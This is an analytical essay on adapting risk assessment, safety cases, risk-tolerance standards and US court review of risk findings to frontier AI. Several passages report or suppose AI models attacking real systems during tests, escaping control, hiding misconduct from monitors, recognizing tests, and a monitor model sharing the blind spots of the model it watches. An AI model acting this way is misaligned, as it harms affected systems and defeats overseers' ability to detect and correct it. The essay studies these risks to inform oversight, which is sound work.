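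Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the systems for which engineers designed the method. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. Developers also keep changing the model, and it may fail in ways that nobody drew on the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

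Reactors were also easier to assess because a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and engineers know the physics of how that can happen. This made Rasmussen's team fairly confident that it had found the important accidents. AI hazards such as fraud, cyberattacks, epidemics and agents that escape control have no physical step in common, so an assessor can't work backward from one event and expect to find them all.

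Bands represent the uncertainty in such a system better than exact figures do, but they widen quickly. When an assessor multiplies five links and knows each only to within a tenfold range, the product could span a 100,000-fold range if all the errors go the same way. If the errors are independent, it would usually fall within a range of about 170-fold. The reactor team started with component rates at least as uncertain as these and ended with only a 25-fold range, which is roughly what the Lewis group found hard to believe.

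The method carries over best to the equipment and procedures around a model. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 cybersecurity tests a year and one in 1,000 has a live internet connection by mistake. Suppose also that the model attacks a real system in 30 percent of those runs, about as often as two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation, and that monitoring misses half of the attacks. The expected number of undetected attacks is

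10,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per year

An auditor could check the first two numbers against ordinary records. The 30 percent is much less reliable, because it came from reconstructions of one incident and could change with the next model.

Common causes are a problem here too. One wrong network setting could expose 1,000 runs at once. The average might still be 1.5 attacks a year, but with 150 attacks in one year out of a hundred and none in the others. If the monitor is an AI model trained in a similar way to the first model, it may miss exactly the attacks that the first model tends to make.

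A developer could still learn from the calculation. Halving the number of misconfigured tests would halve the expected attacks even if the 30 percent figure were wrong, as long as the other numbers stayed the same. In 1979 the NRC still allowed its staff to make this kind of comparison. Lewis and colleagues had similarly recommended that, where data were poor, analysts use the trees to map how accidents could unfold, state the limits of their knowledge, and not be pressed to quantify what they couldn't.

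### Harms that nobody has listed

A tree can't include an accident that no one has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle to assessing frontier AI. They point out that doctors already know what liver damage looks like, so a regulator mostly needs to learn how often a new drug causes it. For AI, analysts can't list the events they would assign probabilities to.

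The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate that relies only on history gives the last two groups no weight. Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group. A separate team of insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each one, and the two teams would repeat the process regularly. The underlying model comes from insurance:

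total loss = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + ... + loss from event N

Both the number of events, N, and the size of each loss are random. If five catastrophes are expected per century and each costs $20 billion on average, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A scenario that nobody had considered, with one chance in 1,000 per year of costing $2 trillion, would add $2 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues cite a federal precedent. Under a terrorism insurance program, the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario also specifies the time and the wind, so insurers can work out which of their policies cover the affected buildings and workers.

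The precedent supports only part of the proposal, because the Atlanta exercise estimates the losses if the bomb goes off, not the probability that it will. Underwriters are good at pricing events for which they have claims records, but for an unprecedented AI disaster they would be guessing much as other experts do. Vivid scenarios also often feel more probable, even though each added detail can only make them less so. Carpenter and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, and they expect that careful scenarios will sometimes show a feared event to be less likely than people assumed.

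Speculating about failures cannot show how many no one has thought of, but it could be useful in practice sooner than the probabilities. A team paid to imagine failures might have suggested the kind of cybersecurity test that Anthropic lacked before its 2026 incidents.

### Arguing that a system is safe

In a safety case, a system's developer presents a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument may include probabilities, but it need not reduce the risk to one number. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other British industries followed.

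In a safety case for a frontier model, the top claim might be that releasing the model won't meaningfully help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer might support that claim by arguing that the model lacks the necessary skills, or that safeguards would stop anyone from using those skills, and would back each argument with test results. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and UK AISI has published sketches of possible safety cases.

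Feakins and colleagues think that this work uses the name "safety case" but leaves out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write theirs at the end, from tests of a finished model. Airliners are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not simply because they passed tests. Feakins and colleagues also found a published AI example that put evidence directly under a claim, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. A case like that can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

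Wisakanto and colleagues worry instead that someone who must argue that a system is safe has a reason to define its use narrowly and leave out inconvenient dangers. The argument can also be weak because it depends on several claims all being true. If it needs five independent claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the argument has a 77 percent chance of holding. A developer can do better with separate arguments that each suffice alone. If two such arguments each have a 90 percent chance of holding, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one holds, but only if they fail independently. A model that recognizes tests, for example, could undermine both the evidence that it lacks a skill and the evidence that it wouldn't use it.

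Safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment share the same main weaknesses, which are omitted hazards and failures with a common cause. But an agency with enough data can carry out a risk assessment itself, while a safety case usually comes from the developer, who knows the system best. A safety case therefore suits a regulator with the legal power to demand proof of safety before release, as Congress provided for pesticides. It is less useful to an agency that, like OSHA, must show that a significant risk exists, because a weak safety case doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

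## Whose risk is counted and what counts as significant

In risk characterization, the last of the four steps, the assessor has to choose how to measure a risk before anyone can call it significant. Individual risk is one person's chance of harm, while societal risk is the chance and size of harm to a whole population. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about an unlikely hazard that could harm anyone on Earth.

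### A worker's risk and the world's

In the Benzene case, industry estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is a risk of at most 1 in 2,000, or 500 in a million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median annual chance of 0.3 percent for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists on a test. That increase converts into the same unit as follows:

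(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 = at least 1,200 expected deaths per year

1,200 ÷ 8 billion × 45 = about 7 in a million per person over 45 years

Righetti's model of bioterrorism has AI raising expected deaths by 12,000 a year, which works out at about 68 in a million.

| | Benzene, industry estimate | Epidemic, surveyed experts | Epidemic, Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 30,000 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
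| Expected deaths per year | 1/3 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| One person's risk over 45 years | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 150,000 | About 1 in 15,000 |

By the experts' figures, a benzene worker's risk is about 74 times the average person's risk from the added epidemics, but the epidemics would kill 3,600 times as many people per year on average as the benzene exposure. By Righetti's figures, the worker's risk is 7 times the average person's, and the epidemics would kill 36,000 times as many people.

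AI would have to cause about 178,000 expected deaths a year for everyone in the world to face Justice Stevens's one-in-a-thousand risk over 45 years. An agency that used that threshold and looked only at individual risk would not consider a smaller number of expected deaths significant if the risk were spread just as evenly.

Averages also don't show whether deaths would be spread out over time or come all at once. The benzene deaths would come one or two at a time, about 15 over 45 years. If the extra 1.2 percent lasted for 45 years, there would be a 42 percent chance of at least one added epidemic. An assessor could correctly report the same estimate as a 7 in a million chance that a given person dies or as the 42 percent chance of an added epidemic.

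### What the comparison assumes

These figures depend on several assumptions, some of which raise them and some of which lower them. Using the minimum death toll understates the epidemic's size, because an epidemic that passes 100,000 deaths might go on to kill millions. Righetti's average is more than a million deaths per epidemic, which is why his expected toll is ten times the experts' even though his added annual probability is slightly lower.

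Using median answers probably understates the toll too. If five experts put the annual chance at 0.1, 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 20 percent, the median is 1.5 percent but the mean is 5.4 percent. Someone who gives the five equal credit should use the mean to calculate expected deaths. Survey researchers like the median because one extreme answer has little effect on it, but this also means it doesn't reflect how extreme that answer is.

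Other assumptions may exaggerate the risk. The experts estimated the chance of an epidemic in 2028, and nobody claims their answers would hold for 45 years, a period used only to match OSHA's practice. A later panel, questioned after AI had passed the virology test, still gave a median of 0.3 percent. If that panel was right, the added risk is close to zero.

The benzene figure is also open to dispute. OSHA later estimated 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, 20 times the industry's figure.

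Spreading the deaths over the whole world lowers each person's risk but doesn't change the expected number of deaths. If all the deaths fell among the 340 million people in the United States, each American's risk over 45 years would be about 1 in 6,300 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 630 by Righetti's, which is higher than the benzene worker's risk. If the epidemic spread evenly around the world and a US agency counted only American deaths, the experts' 1,200 expected deaths would fall to about 51.

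### How agencies have chosen

OSHA uses individual risk because its statute protects each employee, and both of Stevens's examples were odds for one person. EPA also starts from the individual. When it cleans up hazardous-waste sites, it generally aims to keep a highly exposed person's lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Over a 70-year lifetime, the experts' epidemic estimate comes to about 1 in 95,000, inside that range, and Righetti's comes to about 1 in 9,500, just above it. EPA might therefore act on risks of this size at a hazardous-waste site, even though they look trivial beside OSHA's benchmark.

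The main argument for considering individual risk is fairness. If 100 people live beside a factory and each has a 1 in 100 chance of dying from its emissions, the expected toll is one death over a lifetime. That would never show up in national statistics, but few people would think it right to leave the neighbors facing that risk. Considering only individual risk, however, can hide a large total. A lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 sounds negligible, but across the US population it means 3,400 deaths.

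In practice, agencies have given some weight to both each person's risk and the number of people exposed. Curtis Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens in 1987. Agencies always acted on lifetime risks above about 4 in 1,000 when a chemical reached few people, and above about 3 in 10,000 when it reached the whole country. The threshold was roughly 13 times lower for the larger population, but the number of people at risk differed by much more than that.

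### Large accidents at reactors and dams

The NRC's safety goals for reactors concern the average risk to people living near a plant. An accident that gave millions of distant people a small dose would barely affect that average. The 1986 policy that set the goals also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. This guideline is based on how often large releases happen, not on how many people they harm, so it applies wherever the victims live.

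Engineers who want to account for the number of victims often use an F-N curve, which plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. Under the simplest limit, accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen only a tenth as often.

Federal dam owners use limits of this kind. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states, treats an expected loss of more than 0.001 lives a year from one dam as a reason to reduce the risk. Under that limit, a failure that would kill 10 people could have a probability of up to 1 in 10,000 per year, and one that would kill 1,000 people up to 1 in 1,000,000 per year. The Army Corps of Engineers requires a dam to meet both a similar limit on expected deaths and a limit on individual risk. If a failure could kill more than 1,000 people, the Corps calls for a special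 review of the dam's risks and benefits instead of relying on the limit on expected deaths.

An added 1,200 expected deaths a year is 1.2 million times Reclamation's limit, but that limit is for one dam, and it would be unfair to hold a whole technology to it. The United States has roughly 90,000 dams in its national inventory. If each were exactly at the limit, together they would cause 90 expected deaths a year. The experts' estimate is well above 90 if it includes deaths worldwide, but only 51 if it is limited to Americans. Righetti's estimate is above 90 even for Americans alone, at about 510 deaths. Whether AI-assisted epidemics look worse than the country's dams therefore depends partly on whether the agency counts foreigners.

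Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. The Netherlands has used a limit for hazardous industrial sites under which an accident that kills ten times as many people may be only a hundredth as likely. Supporters argue that a disaster does damage beyond its death toll, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community. Critics respond that someone who dies in a disaster matters no more than someone who dies alone, and that money spent on preventing rare disasters could often save more people elsewhere.

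Neither kind of line was designed for catastrophes as large as those people fear from AI. Extended to 100,000 deaths, the Dutch limit would be 1 in 10 trillion per year, and no conceivable evidence could show that an AI model meets it. The Corps's switch to a special review seems more sensible for such cases, since it leaves the judgment to people who can weigh the benefits and answer for the decision.

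### What developers report

The closest thing to risk characterization for frontier AI comes from its developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models it used only internally. Anthropic rated as "very low but not negligible" both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk that they would help individuals or small groups get known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from entirely new weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty".

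None of these ratings has a number attached. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems, and says it means the term in its plain sense. The comparison with benzene used an epidemic with 100,000 deaths and a 1 percent annual chance of one, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic would count that epidemic as catastrophic or rate that chance "very low".

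Anthropic also gives two versions of each risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and an attacker needs only one. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero even if the five together caused 1,200 expected deaths a year. The absolute figure is therefore more useful to a regulator.

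An industry-wide figure needs evidence from more than one company. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies used internally.

The February report also goes beyond risk assessment into what the 1983 committee called risk management. Because Anthropic considers the risks low, it concludes that its continued development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic profits from the benefits it is weighing, and the risks fall mostly on people outside the company.

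### The August rating and its reviewers

Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. It raised its rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal processing leads it toward conduct that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

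The argument in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks more like a calculation than the one in February. It considers three kinds of misalignment: kinds that Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in most situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

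But the inputs are verbal estimates. For example, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations is "very unlikely", and Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm from it. One reader might reasonably take these to mean a 5 percent probability of such misalignment, with 45 percent of the harm unmitigated. Another might just as reasonably take them to mean 0.1 percent and 25 percent, which makes the risk 90 times lower.

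In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that the equation is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure its parts. He also disputes the "somewhat likely", because if a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody knew, the company would badly misunderstand the model and be poorly placed to prevent harm. He doubts that monitoring would catch serious misconduct, since Anthropic did not notice its models breaking into real systems during tests until it reviewed old records. These are good objections, although he agrees that the overall risk was low.

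In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

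If limited capability keeps the risk low, the rating is short-lived, because each new model may remove some of that protection. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

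In its other reviews, METR also accepted the rating but faulted the support for it. METR (2026) agreed with the February rating for automated research because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In August, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

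Outsiders can't always check METR's reasoning either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

A rating can also be wrong because a control it relies on wasn't running. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The February rating fell within that period, and the February report listed real-time filters among the protections. Contractors are unlikely attackers, so the gap may have added little risk, but it shows why an assessor should check that a control is working before giving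 credit for it.

### How much risk a developer will accept

A risk tolerance is the most risk an organization will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. A developer might say that its models must add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 100,000 people. This would allow at least 10 expected deaths a year. Ten developers with the same tolerance and separate risks could together add a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, so a regulator would need to set a total and divide it among them.

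AI developers seldom state precisely how much risk they will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

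The scores partly reflect the choice of criteria, which came from earlier work at SaferAI, the scorers' own organization. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful in practice. Even so, a policy that combined the best existing practice from each company would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so the low scores aren't simply the result of criteria that are impossible to meet.

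Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for companies to state their risk tolerance. First, an unstated tolerance is still implied by the safeguards a company chooses to pay for, but outsiders can't examine it. Second, a written tolerance makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. This matters because some companies have weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, and several measure their risk against their competitors', which would let standards fall across the whole industry.

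A numerical tolerance would also be open to manipulation. A developer that promised to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 would have a strong incentive to produce an estimate of 1 in 11,000, and the inputs are so uncertain that it could probably do so without lying. The tolerance would need an outside assessor, or at least rules set in advance for converting test results into probabilities, similar to EPA's defaults for chemicals.

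### Whether one number can carry the uncertainty

Anthropic's August rating combined risk and uncertainty in one word. By thezvi's account, the argument led to a rating of "very low" for the pathways it covered, and the company raised it to "low" because it had become less certain. The mathematics supports this, because an assessor who is less certain about the same median estimate should report a higher expected risk. Suppose the median estimate of the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, with a 90 percent range that extends a factor of ten in each direction. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve, the mean, or expected risk, is about 2.7 in 10,000. If the range extends a factor of 100 in each direction, the mean is about 50 in 10,000.

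A single figure can't show where the uncertainty comes from. Consider two AI models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year. The first could cause one through a chance event, such as a configuration error, that is equally likely every year. The second has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden tendency that would cause a disaster with 10 percent probability each year, and is otherwise harmless. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 percent for the first model and 6.5 percent for the second.

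The second model looks slightly safer, but it calls for a different response. More backups and better procedures would help with the first model. The second would justify spending a lot on a test that could detect the tendency, and delaying release until the results came in, because if the model has the tendency, every copy has it and the true annual risk is ten times the reported figure.

Most of the worry about misalignment is of the second kind. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models might hide misconduct better, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. According to thezvi, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models were better at hiding misconduct. An honest risk characterization would therefore give at least two estimates, one assuming models can't hide misconduct and one assuming they can, and state how likely the assessor thinks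 each case is. The 1983 committee asked for roughly this in its definition of risk characterization.

Two rough estimates could be enough for a decision if both fell on the same side of a stated tolerance. No developer can yet claim a margin for misalignment like the NRC's for prompt deaths, because METR's reviewers doubt that available methods would reveal a higher risk.

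## Which risk findings courts have upheld and struck down

When a US agency restricts an industry because of a risk, the affected companies usually sue, and groups that want a stricter rule often sue too. The judges decide whether the law gave the agency the power to act and whether its evidence supports its conclusion, but they don't redo the risk assessment. Since the Benzene decision required OSHA to find a significant risk, appeals courts have reviewed risk findings on many hazards, upholding some that rested on poor data and striking down others that rested on a great deal of it.

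### The standards of review

The statutes on workplaces and consumer products use the substantial evidence test, which requires evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". For most other agency decisions, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to set aside anything arbitrary or capricious. An agency passes that test if it considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice. Some regional appeals courts treat substantial evidence as the stricter test.

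Under either test, judges must accept a conclusion that a reasonable person could have reached, even if they would have decided differently. They consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply better ones in court. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many regulatory cases, expects OSHA to identify its evidence, explain its reasoning, state its assumptions candidly and say why it rejected contrary evidence. Deciding whether a rule's benefits justify its costs usually raises a separate legal question, as do EPA's endangerment findings about air pollutants under the Clean Air Act.

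### Weak studies that agreed

In 1984 OSHA lowered its limit for ethylene oxide, a gas used for sterilizing, from 50 ppm to 1 ppm. An association of users of the gas sued, arguing that the evidence was too weak. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new limit in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986).

The evidence had obvious faults. At a Swedish factory, researchers found three cases of leukemia among 230 workers, when 0.2 would be expected, but the group was small and had also handled another chemical. A study of an American plant found no leukemia but an excess of pancreatic cancer and Hodgkin's disease, and its lead author testified that the results were evidence against a link with leukemia. The rats in one animal experiment caught a virus. In another, an infection killed many of the rats, and leukemia rose at 50 ppm but not at 100 ppm.

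The users challenged each study separately. The court replied that this ignored the studies' combined evidence, and that OSHA had admitted the flaws, answered the criticisms and treated none of the worker studies as conclusive. The court's reasoning is good when the flaws are unrelated, since a virus in American rats can't explain leukemia in Swedish workers. If four studies each had a 30 percent chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that all four were wrong would be under 1 percent, but it would be much higher if they shared a flaw.

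OSHA estimated the risk from the rat experiment with the best data, extrapolating in a straight line to zero dose. It calculated 634 to 1,093 extra deaths per 10,000 workers at 50 ppm and 12 to 23 at 1 ppm. Even the lowest figure is above Justice Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA called the risk remaining at 1 ppm significant but didn't set a lower limit because it couldn't show that industry could meet one.

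The users argued that a straight line with no threshold was the same presumption that the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected for benzene. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because OSHA had used the presumption to estimate the risk this time, whereas in the benzene rule it had used the presumption instead of an estimate. Other participants had also calculated risks at 1 ppm and below. The users' main witness for a threshold said only that "it seems reasonable to believe" a safe level exists.

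The White House budget office had also disputed OSHA's assumption that 20 percent of hospital workers breathed at least 20 ppm. It thought the true share was between zero and 1.2 percent. The judges said that the error, if there was one, made no difference. They seem to have mistakenly compared the budget office's total of 125 cancers avoided with OSHA's rate of 12 deaths per 10,000 workers. Their conclusion still holds, because OSHA bases its decisions on each worker's risk, which doesn't depend on how many others face it.

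OSHA also lost on its decision not to limit short-term exposure. It had drafted a limit of 10 ppm for any 15-minute period, then dropped it after the budget office objected. OSHA reasoned that employers who met the eight-hour average would also reduce the peaks. A hospital workers' union pointed out that someone could breathe 480 ppm for one minute and still average 1 ppm over an eight-hour day. OSHA had made no findings about patterns of exposure, so the court told it to reconsider.

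In the same opinion, the judges accepted OSHA's view that nobody had shown short bursts of exposure to be worse than the same dose spread over a longer time. They deferred to the agency on this disputed toxicology, but not on an assumption about workplaces that it could have checked.

### A precise estimate from the wrong homes

Three years earlier, another court had rejected a risk estimate that was also based on rat data. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, banned the use in homes and schools of a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde. It calculated that someone who spent 16 hours a day for nine years in a home insulated with the foam would have an added cancer risk of up to 51 in a million. The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

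The estimate was meant to apply to an average insulated home, but 827 of the 1,164 homes in the data belonged to people who had complained about the foam. A Canadian study that was also in evidence suggests how much this could matter. Insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries averaged 0.020 ppm more formaldehyde than uninsulated homes, while randomly chosen insulated homes averaged only 0.006 ppm more. The Commission replied that the Canadians had ignored the age of the insulation, which gives off less gas over time. It didn't explain why it had relied on complaint homes instead of testing a random sample.

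The cancer data came from one experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal tumors after breathing an average of 14.3 ppm, about 180 times the average level in the insulated homes. Industry countered with 11 studies of about 10,000 exposed workers, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The judges accepted that these studies were too small to rule out a risk of 1 in 20,000. But they held that the Commission couldn't base a precise estimate on a single experiment, and said that 20 more or 20 fewer tumors would have changed the prediction drastically.

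That last claim is doubtful. If we draw a straight line through the one result, 20 fewer tumors would lower the estimate from 51 to about 41 in a million, and 20 more would raise it to about 61. The 180-fold extrapolation was a much larger source of uncertainty. In a footnote, the judges called the straight-line assumption controversial, but they did not rule on it.

Their objection to the words "up to" was stronger. The Commission's model gave a range from 0 to 51 in a million, so a reader couldn't tell whether the risk was probably near the top or near the bottom. To find an unreasonable risk, as the statute required, the Commission had to weigh how severe and how likely the injuries were against the harm the ban would do to manufacturers and consumers. It couldn't use an upper bound as the likelihood in that comparison.

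The Commission's second ground for the ban, irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, had the same weakness. Some families had left their homes and a few people had gone to the hospital, and the judges agreed that the complaints identified "a real problem". But the only estimate of how common the irritation would be was that somewhat less than 20 percent of people might react at 0.25 ppm, three times the average level in insulated homes.

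CPSC asked for a rehearing, arguing among other things that the court had wrongly demanded precise estimates of cancer risk, but the Fifth Circuit refused. In October, CPSC (1983) said it still considered the foam hazardous. The agency's complaint about precision was fair, because the plurality in the Benzene case had said that OSHA need not calculate an exact probability. But the agency still should not have used data from one kind of home to estimate the risk in another.

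The D.C. Circuit later cited the formaldehyde case as one in which significant evidence contradicted a single study. OSHA's risk estimates for ethylene oxide also came from one rat experiment, but its other studies supported the same conclusion. OSHA also had far more room for error. Its lower risk estimate at the old exposure limit was about 1,200 times the Commission's upper estimate, although OSHA assumed a working life of exposure and the Commission assumed nine years.

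### One rule for 428 substances

By 1988 OSHA had issued full standards for only 24 substances, and it thought reviewing the rest one at a time would take decades. So in 1989 it set limits for 428 substances in a single rule, which it estimated would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year. Industry groups sued, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which thought many of the limits were too weak. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule.

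The judges did not object to combining substances, but they held that each limit needed its own evidence and explanation. A total of 683 deaths doesn't justify each limit, because a few of the substances could account for nearly all of the deaths. For most of the 428 substances, OSHA summarized some studies and announced a limit without estimating the risk or explaining why the evidence supported that limit. Its limit for bismuth telluride appeared to come from one study that found almost no effects in animals at several times that concentration. OSHA cited no studies for its limit on aluminum welding fumes.

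Other limits looked too lenient. OSHA acknowledged that its new limit for vinyl bromide would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and it didn't claim that a lower limit was infeasible. It said it had lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis.

OSHA said it had not estimated the risks because nobody had developed dose-response models for most substances that don't cause cancer. It had relied instead on safety factors, setting some limits well below the lowest dose known to do harm. The court replied that OSHA had estimated risks for lead and cotton dust, and that it had not explained how it chose the safety factors. EPA's calculation for benzene, which gives a reason for each of its four factors, would have met the second objection. The first is harder to meet, because a safety factor produces an acceptable dose, not a probability of harm. The judges thought OSHA's method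 closely resembled its old claim that the benefits of the benzene rule were "likely to be appreciable". They did not decide whether a well-explained safety factor could ever support a finding of significant risk.

According to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, OSHA went back in March 1993 to enforcing only the older limits, most of which dated from 1971. The judges had accepted that most or all of the substances probably pose a significant risk at some level. Workers therefore lost the limits backed by good evidence along with those that had none, which is a drawback of reviewing so many findings as one rule.

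A general finding of risk can be enough for a rule that requires warnings rather than exposure limits. In 1988 the Third Circuit upheld an OSHA standard that makes employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals. OSHA had found a significant risk to workers exposed to such chemicals in general, and the court did not require a separate finding for every substance and industry. A warning label is useful whatever the chemical is, but choosing an exposure limit of 1 ppm over 5 ppm requires evidence about that chemical.

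### Defaults, evidence and the statute's wording

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but leaves traces of chloroform, which causes tumors in rodents. EPA sets a health goal for each contaminant at a level where it expects no harm, and then an enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible. In 1994 it proposed a goal of zero for chloroform. It had no evidence of a threshold below which chloroform is harmless, so it used its default assumption that risk rises in a straight line from zero dose.

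By March 1998 EPA had that evidence. An expert panel had concluded that chloroform causes cancer by killing cells, which the body then replaces, and that doses too low to kill cells should cause no cancer. EPA agreed. It calculated a goal of 600 ppb for cancer, which included a 1,000-fold margin, and proposed 300 ppb to guard against liver damage as well. In December it set the goal at zero anyway, saying it wanted to consult its science advisers before departing from a long-held policy.

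In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. The drinking water statute requires EPA to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science", and the court held that evidence EPA expected to have later did not count as available. EPA also argued that a nonzero goal might have to be as low as 70 ppb, once it reconsidered how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from water. The court answered that this uncertainty could justify a goal of 70 ppb, but not zero.

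The chlorine industry had not challenged the straight-line default itself, so EPA can still use it when the evidence about a chemical is insufficient. EPA lost because it kept the default after concluding that the evidence had displaced it. Three years later, in *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2003), the same court considered a claim under the same statute that EPA's limits on radioactive elements in water ignored the best science. According to a later Justice Department filing, the judges rejected the claim because EPA had used the most recent federal guidance on radiation protection. EPA had not found a threshold in that case.

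A statute's wording can also make the size of a risk irrelevant. In the 1980s the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated a person's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. But Congress had banned color additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled that this ban had no exception for trivial risks and overturned both approvals.

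The orange dye's estimated risk was 19 times smaller than the risk from chlorinated water that Stevens had called plainly insignificant. The FDA lost despite its careful quantitative assessment because the law did not make the decision depend on one.

### Reactor waste and terrorism

Courts have considered very rare and deliberate harms mostly under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions such as licensing a reactor. NEPA gives an agency no power to restrict an industry. In these cases, the agency usually wants to leave a risk out, while a project's opponents want it studied. A NEPA ruling can therefore show when an agency must analyze an uncertain risk, but not how much evidence the agency would need to impose a limit.

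The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), which concerned nuclear waste. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its licensing boards to assume that waste in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment. The NRC conceded that water might someday enter a storage site and carry radioactive material out, and it called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable". An appeals court ruled that the assumption kept a real uncertainty from affecting licensing decisions. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling.

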